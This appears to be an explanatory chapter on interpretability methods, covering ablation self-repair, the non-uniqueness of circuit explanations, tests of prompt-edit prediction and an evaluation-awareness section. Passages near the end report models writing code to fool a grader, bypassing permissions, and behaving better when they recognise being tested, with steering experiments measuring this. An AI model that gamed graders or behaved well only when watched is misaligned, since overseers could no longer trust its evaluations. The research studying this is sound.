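where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and that removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored 60% of the loss. A researcher who keeps only components with an ablation effect above 0.3 would discard this head.

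The share of a removed head's effect that the network restores varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several models processing ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. On average, the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the network overcorrected, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

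Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron to respond. Before the model computes its logits, layer norm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything else counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

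If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore restores more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect is especially strong when a head is set to zero, so the choice of replacement value affects how important the head appears.

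A researcher can detect self-repair by repeating the ablation while holding all later components, including the layer norm scale, at their values from the unaltered run. The logit then falls by the full 0.5, and the difference between the two results measures the repair. Holding the later components fixed also blocks the head's normal influence through them, so this test can only supplement ordinary ablation.

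### A reaction or a standing opposition

A later component can appear to compensate even if it does the same thing in every run. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a paper from October 2026, argue that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. Suppose that component A normally adds 0.5 to a logit, and that removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because of component B. Two different mechanisms fit these numbers:

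| | A at full strength | A at half strength | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup that starts only when A is gone | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| B always opposes A | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the first row, B responds to the removal of A, which is pre-emption inside the network. In the second, removing A only takes away what B was opposing. Holding B at its original value gives a drop of 0.5 in both rows, so that control cannot distinguish the two cases, but the middle column can.

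Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing a signal gradually. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied those neurons along a scale $\lambda$, on which +1 is the normal value, −1 the value for the opposite statement, and 0 the midpoint between them. They then measured how much each of a set of later directions in the network, many of them single neurons, contributed to the answer. They propose that the contribution of a direction $r$ follows a straight line:

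$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The direction counteracts the signal if $\gamma_r$ is negative and passes it on if $\gamma_r$ is positive. A backup that starts only after enough damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −0.5 and +0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Directions whose weights were more closely aligned with the signal tended to have steeper slopes, which supports the idea that the opposition exists before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small followed a line on the sentences about Mary and John, and all seven were counterweights.

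The scale also shows that setting a neuron to zero does not always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so the midpoint is 3. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -3$, a signal for "false" three times as strong as normal. On the false statement, it corresponds to $\lambda = +3$, which triples the original signal. Some of the noise in measurements of self-repair may therefore come from ablations that change the signal by different amounts on different prompts.

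Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to changes in layer norm, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The figures come from different interventions. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, but reversing a signal may not. The evidence for counterweights also comes mostly from one task and one position in the text. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. A good fit at two intermediate values makes a sudden switch unlikely for these directions, but it doesn't show that self-repair on ordinary text works the same way.

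If component B is a backup for component A, then A contributed 0.5 in the original run, and an ablation effect of 0.2 underestimates it. If B is a counterweight, it was already cancelling 0.3 of A's contribution in that run, so 0.2 is A's correct net effect on the output. To find out which number to report, a researcher has to measure B's contribution before changing anything, then weaken A in steps.

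## Whether an internal explanation is unique

Before a researcher can overwrite or weaken a component, she has to decide what counts as one. The model's developers have already decided how to split text into tokens, so everyone who studies the prompt "So long and thanks for" starts from the same five. There is no standard way to divide the inside of the network. One researcher may treat a layer as a single MLP block, another as thousands of neurons, and a third as a set of directions in activation space.

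The number of causes also depends on whether we describe a layer by its neurons or by other directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output is $h_1 + h_2$. If we describe the layer by its neurons, the output has two causes. But we can also describe it by the directions $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then $\sqrt{2}\,u$, so $u$ is the only cause and $v$ has no effect. Both descriptions correctly predict the result of every intervention. A layer with 3,072 neurons has a huge but finite number of groups of neurons, and infinitely many possible sets of directions.

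Learning the units from data does not remove the ambiguity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation $a$ as a list of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs $a$ from the list. If $r$ computes the features and $q$ the reconstruction, training minimises $\|a - q(r(a))\|^2$ plus a penalty for having many active features. Joshi and colleagues point out that mixing the features with any invertible function $m$, and unmixing them before reconstruction, leaves the error unchanged:

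$$q\big(m^{-1}(m(r(a)))\big) = q(r(a))$$

Two blends of speech and music could therefore replace separate features for speech and music. The penalty rules out many blends, but several sets of features can still score about equally well.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory researchers use to explain a network by an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

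The Stanford AI Lab introduction illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, $S_1$, and then adds the third. To test whether L3 holds $S_1$, a researcher first runs the hypothesized algorithm on (1, 3, 5), where $S_1$ is 4 and the output is 9, and on (4, 5, 6), where $S_1$ is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing 4 with 9 as the value of $S_1$ in the first run changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. She then copies the value of L3 from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5). This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. If the network outputs 14, it matches the algorithm on this swap. If it matches for all pairs of inputs, L3 plays the role of $S_1$. The interchange intervention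 accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match.

A rival hypothesis, that the network adds the last two numbers first, makes a different prediction:

| Hypothesis | Sum in the first run | Sum in the second run | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the first two numbers first | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Adds the last two numbers first | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

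Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so no experiment on the inputs alone can distinguish them. Swapping the values of hidden neurons can sometimes do so, but not always. Suppose the hidden neurons copy the three inputs and the output neuron adds them all at once. Swapping L1 and L2 together gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, and swapping L2 and L3 together gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Each hypothesis passes its own test for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either intermediate sum. Perfect agreement shows that a group of neurons affects the output as the sum would, but not that the network has added anything by that point.

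### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available kind of evidence would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one.

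The researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

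As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, but did not make explanations unique. The counts include the same algorithm in different places as separate explanations, so they overstate the number of different ideas about how the network works. But the two XOR algorithms do differ in their intermediate steps.

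Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They find it more promising to require evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out are irrelevant. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on ten simulated systems with known explanations. The researchers also altered the systems to make those explanations wrong. Of more than thirty measures, only causal ones that also intervene on the omitted parts reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones. This is good evidence that such tests catch errors, but it does not show that only one explanation would pass, because the researchers specified by hand how each explanation matched its system.

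### Maps that can align anything

So far each variable has matched a group of whole neurons. Researchers usually allow more general matches by using an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. To swap a variable, they apply $\phi$ to the activations from both runs, copy the chosen entries from one list to the other, and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. In DAS, $\phi$ is normally a learned rotation.

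Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, however nonlinear, some $\phi$ aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
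4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, an activation identifies the input, so a flexible enough map $\phi$ can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. Under the third, $\phi$ can send the result of a swap to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. In effect, $\phi$ can be a lookup table. The assumptions are mild for language models, where different prompts almost surely lead to different activations.

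The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find them. They used reversible neural networks of up to eight layers as maps. One task used sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. These models had random weights and do not satisfy the fifth assumption. They could not do the task at all, so the algorithm must have come from the map. A simpler task asks whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both non-matching. On that task, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

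Simple maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but flexible maps can find variables that the network does not encode.

### Weighing complexity and demanding generalisation

One reply is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps agreed almost perfectly only with the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that the linear maps revealed more about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Nobody has a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, the classifiers used to extract information from activations, without resolving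 it.

Another reply is to require that the map work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The ordinary test set had not revealed this weakness because its new sentences used the same names as the training set. A useful test therefore has to vary something that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, in this case the names.

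Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the theory along these lines. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map aligns with it, since the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. If we explain this by a general procedure for comparing relations, we expect her to manage with pairs of arrows too. A good explanation of a network should likewise predict its behaviour on new inputs, and perhaps after further training, which an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect. For two of the three algorithms for the same-or-different task, the learned maps worked almost perfectly on the trained network.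 Geiger and colleagues remark that even multi-layer networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but this was true only of the third algorithm, which begins by copying the first object.

Researchers who train the network themselves can choose the match in advance. The Stanford AI Lab introduction describes how to train the addition network on swapped runs as well as ordinary ones, so that it learns to output 14 when L3 comes from the run on (4, 5, 6). This ensures that the chosen explanation fits, though others may fit too.

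### Linear maps can invent variables too

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues reason that if a variable can be read out linearly, later parts of a system can probably use it easily. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has both a nonlinear representation and a causal role, although small recurrent networks contain nonlinear representations.

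But linear maps can also find variables that the model does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*, a paper from November 2026. They invent a false rule of English in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". Imagine a model with one neuron, $g$, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no effect on the verb. A separate direction, $n$, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and it is −1 for both words. Now describe the model by the variables

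$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g$$

In a sentence about a man, $z_1$ is −1 and $z_2$ is 0. Copying only $z_1$ from a sentence about a woman changes $z_1$ to +1. Converting back gives $n = z_2 + z_1 = 1$, so the model outputs "are", as the false rule predicts. The reverse swap gives "is", which also fits the rule. The linear map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

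In the real model Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues found such a map, which consisted of a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. That case is harmless because nobody would believe the rule, but they found a more plausible rule in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Earlier researchers had proposed that models use a variable for carrying the one. If they do, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well. The map had linked a direction that separates sums with and without a carry to another direction that raises or lowers the answer by ten.

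To test whether the model needs these two dimensions, the researchers removed them. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with no change when they removed random pairs of dimensions. This alone is not conclusive, because other components might have compensated for the loss. But similar maps could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no algorithm for addition would do.

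Such cases are related to the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found, but the direction that controls the output need not be dormant. The swap may produce a state that the model often reaches from other prompts, so checking whether the state is realistic could miss the problem. In the gender example, patching the whole activation should reveal the problem, because replacing everything the model computed at "man" with its values at "woman" would leave the verb singular.

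### What an intervention on refusal establishes

Joshi and colleagues recommend asking which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish, a group they call an equivalence class. A question has an identifiable answer if every explanation in the class implies the same answer, even when nobody knows which explanation is right.

If a researcher overwrites a layer's activations and the model refuses more often, the result supports a claim about the layer's effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist with new jailbreaks. Similarly, finding a change that would have made the model refuse one prompt supports a claim about other prompts only if the researcher makes a further assumption about how the model works.

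Suppose that adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse. The direction might represent a harmful request, a decision to refuse, or a blend of harm and, say, formal language. All three explanations predict the observed refusals, so those refusals can't distinguish between them. Asking the model to translate a harmful sentence could separate the first two. If the model complies, a direction for harmful content should still be active, but one for the decision to refuse should not. Harmful requests in informal language would help test the third.

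A researcher's purpose determines how much she needs to separate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a subspace containing several related concepts may be enough for steering, but that editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding its individual element. Someone who only wants to make a model refuse more often may not need to know which of the three explanations is right, as long as she doesn't rely on the direction in cases where their predictions differ.

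### Whether circuits recur and whether they are specific

The choice of units also affects what researchers learn about a circuit. A circuit that explains how a model adds should recur from one sum to the next, and removing it should harm addition more than it harms unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

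For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and tested the model on 200 other examples. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task after removing each of the other tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with two scoring methods, one based on integrated gradients and one that passes relevance backwards through the network. The table gives median reuse and average specificity gaps.

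| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, relevance | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred but were hardly specific to a task, and the opposite was true of circuits of neurons. Part of the reason is that the larger circuits consist mostly of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing a block removes thousands of neurons, so it can be expected to impair every task. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions. Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only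 slightly more consistent.

The pattern has exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for the sentences about names did not change the model's accuracy on them. The heads and blocks that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit were quite specific to addition. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The scoring method also mattered. For heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher comparing circuits from different methods could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

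An explanation of one output can have low reuse and still be correct, since the model may use different neurons for 47 + 63 and 12 + 15. But a list of neurons found for one sum is then little help in explaining another. The tasks were also short and the models small, so the results may differ for long answers or larger models.

### Dividing a text into units

Explaining an output by intervening on the prompt avoids much of this ambiguity because it requires a smaller claim. The Stanford AI Lab introduction treats these interventions as causal models with only two variables, the input and the output. They need no alignment map, and anyone can read the edited prompt and run it again.

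The fixed list of tokens helps less when the explanation is about phrases. A prompt of 20 tokens can be divided into consecutive phrases in $2^{19}$, or 524,288, ways, and the division affects the scores. Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I unlock a phone without its owner noticing?" only if the question contains both "unlock" and "without its owner noticing". Each phrase then has a Shapley value of 1/2. If a researcher splits the second phrase into "without its owner" and "noticing", and the model refuses only when all three units are present, each gets 1/3, so the score for "unlock" falls by a third even though the word and the model are the same.

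Concepts are even harder to separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately from the activations. Prompt edits have the same problem. If every rewrite that makes a review negative also changes its topic from the acting to the plot, we cannot tell from the model's response which change mattered. This is easier to fix in text, because a writer can write a negative review of the acting and read it to check that the topic has stayed the same.

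Like a flexible alignment map, a program that writes the edits can perform computation that the researcher attributes to the model. A reader would notice if the program had inserted a word like "awful", but an alignment map leaves no visible trace.

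## Experiments that compare the two kinds of evidence

Anyone can edit a prompt and run it, so prompt edits can be used to check claims about a model's internals. If an activation reveals why a model made a mistake, someone who inspects that activation should be better at predicting which edits will prevent the mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this on almost 2,800 prompt edits for two models and found no such advantage.

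### Predicting what an edit will do

Their program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a model and tries to explain it by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question, which another model then answers for every response. The question never changes, so the rates from different experiments are comparable.
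3. An Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate has changed.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the program discards weak cases.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function computes `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as if `max` were the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

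The other experiments in this case show why it helps to test several edits. Renaming only `max` reduced the error rate to 17%, and renaming only `min` reduced it to 7%. The interaction between the two names is 0.87 − 0.17 − 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.66, which is most of the original error rate. The names `upper` and `lower` produced the error 57% of the time, so the cause seems to be the idea of a range more than the exact words. The error didn't depend on the rest of the script, since the rate was 93% when the function appeared alone.

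Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results from each investigation, not the agent's explanations, because many of those probably miss something. From each investigation, they take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. They leave out claims in between, so sampling noise is unlikely to decide a label. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent thought each of them worth testing. Further filters remove vague mechanisms, edits that change several things at once, and results that a second attempt fails to reproduce. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

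A second agent, the predictor, then reads the conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of an activation. The third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the active features with a short label for each. In earlier tests, all three had helped an agent discover a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model.

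The table gives the AUROC for the Gemma claims. This is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| The predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
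| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at prediction. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for all the unfiltered claims, and for a model that writes out its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

### Why reading did not help

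The predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because the correct answer is itself the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would get the answer directly, and one that could patch activations might come close to doing so. CHIVE therefore compares prompt interventions with *observations* of activations, and does not measure how well patching would predict the effect of an edit.

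The tools made some predictions better and others worse. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change this recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's output gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The edit had no effect, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

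In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name without copying it, and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

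The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 claims. Vaguer clues were common, but they appeared for 30% of the false claims as well as 47% of the true ones, and they added almost nothing to what the conversation already suggested. With the autoencoder, predictors also answered more often that an edit would have no effect. Their accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

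This may be a limit of the tools, or the activations may not contain the relationship, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or circuits. One reason to expect the second explanation is that an activation belongs to one run of the model, while the effect of an edit is a difference between two runs. The hidden quirks were easier to find because training a model on a narrow quirk leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, such as an active representation of a secret word. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

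The test may be unfair to the tools because it includes only behaviours that an edit to the text can switch on or off, and these suit a predictor that reads the text. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without running the model, so we don't know how high a score is possible.

In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. Anthropic, where three of the four work, uses such tools in its safety reports for more complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. These reports often include claims about what a model believed, for instance that it viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based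 on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervening.

The tools might still be defended as a way to generate hypotheses for others to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this use in four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have read about the cases. The published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The right guess could therefore be reached without the tool, though the tool may have made the researchers more confident in it.

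### Tracing a suggestion through the model

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) starts with a prompt edit known to affect the output and uses patching to find where that effect travels. The researchers gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts and asked whether each description's author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts also contained the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models seldom acknowledged the suggestion. The researchers found clear mentions of it in 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

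Two responses to the same prompt can differ completely by chance, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. Im and colleagues therefore keep the response fixed. They run the model on one text twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it, and compare the probabilities of the next token at every position. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities at position $t$ with the two prompts, the size of the effect is the average KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$. After an intervention on the second run, the share of the effect it has reproduced is

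$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{\text{edited}})}{\text{average } D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}$$

Fixing the response also excludes any effect the suggestion has on the verdict by changing the text that comes before it. For example, the suggestion might lead a model to write a harsher first sentence, which then leads to a harsher verdict. This method measures the suggestion's effect on the probabilities of the words in the first sentence, but not that sentence's effect on the verdict. The recovery figures are therefore shares of the effect on next-token probabilities, not shares of the changed verdicts.

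Im and colleagues trained a small network, the edit module, to find candidate locations. It reads the residual stream at each position after a layer near the middle of the model and adds a vector to it. Training adjusts the module until the model's output after one prompt resembles its output after the other. A module trained to match the activations themselves did so more closely but reproduced the output less well. For DeepSeek, recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4%, and for Gemma it could be negative, meaning the edits moved the output further from its target.

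They then used integrated gradients to score the vector added at each position, and checked the scores by removing individual vectors. The highest scores were mostly at the words of the final question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Words that state the argument scored lower. In Gemma, 29.5% of indentation tokens scored in the top 5%.

The module is an addition to the model, so its edits might work through mechanisms the model itself does not use. Im and colleagues therefore tested the locations by patching activations at the question and filler tokens in the model without the module. This recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Filler tokens alone accounted for 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone accounted for 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the chosen tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the effect as patching the same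 number of random tokens.

Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. It is clearly more than chance, but over 80% of the difference remained after the patch. We can't conclude that the rest is stored at some other set of tokens. There are at least three places it could come from:

- The patch doesn't touch the other words of the response, which may carry the suggestion too.
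- The suggestion itself appears in only one of the prompts, so its tokens have no counterpart to swap. Later layers can go on reading it directly.
- The patch mixes states from two runs, and the mixture may disturb the output and hide part of the recovery.

The recovery percentages also depend on the scale of the measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so if a patch moved all the logits the same fraction $f$ of the way to their target, the recovery would be $1 - (1-f)^2$. A recovery of 16.2% would then mean that the logits had moved only about 8.5% of the way, and 19.3% would mean about 10%.

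Even so, patching shows that part of the suggestion's influence passes through line breaks and the wording of the question. After one patch that reduced this influence, Gemma was more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" at an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". The evidence covers only one sentence and one kind of task, so the influence of other suggestions may pass through other parts of the prompt.

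### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Steering has been the main source of causal evidence in research on it. If models behave well only because they recognise tests, good test results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. What models write is an unreliable guide to whether they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

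In 2025, Anthropic tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The researchers steered the model along features from a sparse autoencoder and along differences between pairs of prompts, such as ones that call a scenario fictional or real (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). They examined the effects in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audits (Anthropic, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). The steered model mentioned tests much less and sometimes misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which describes the experiment second-hand, puts the increase at 0% to 8%.

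More misbehaviour after steering could have two explanations. A natural one is that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. The other is that the steering vector may have weakened its good behaviour directly. Many tests consist of harmful requests, so a vector that represents "this is a test" might overlap with one that represents "this request is harmful".

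Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* and measure how much it matters in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activation differed between sentences of reasoning that mention a test and other sentences. They then held those neurons at their average value for the other sentences, rather than steering the model. Doing this to 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of tests, while doing it to random neurons had little effect. With larger sets of neurons, the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

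The missing sentences about tests cannot fully explain this. Among questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. When random neurons were held fixed instead, the rate was 54.5%.

To separate the remaining explanations, Feng and colleagues estimated a direction $\hat{r}$ for refusal in each layer by comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. If the intervention changes a layer's MLP output by $\Delta$, they apply only

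$$\Delta - (\hat{r} \cdot \Delta)\,\hat{r}$$

which leaves the refusal part of the output as it was. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but some of the refusals came back. Comparing the refusal rates with no intervention, with the full one and with this restricted one divides the drop in refusals into three parts:

| Source of the drop in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Answers that originally mentioned a test, apart from the refusal direction | 4–10% |
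| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |
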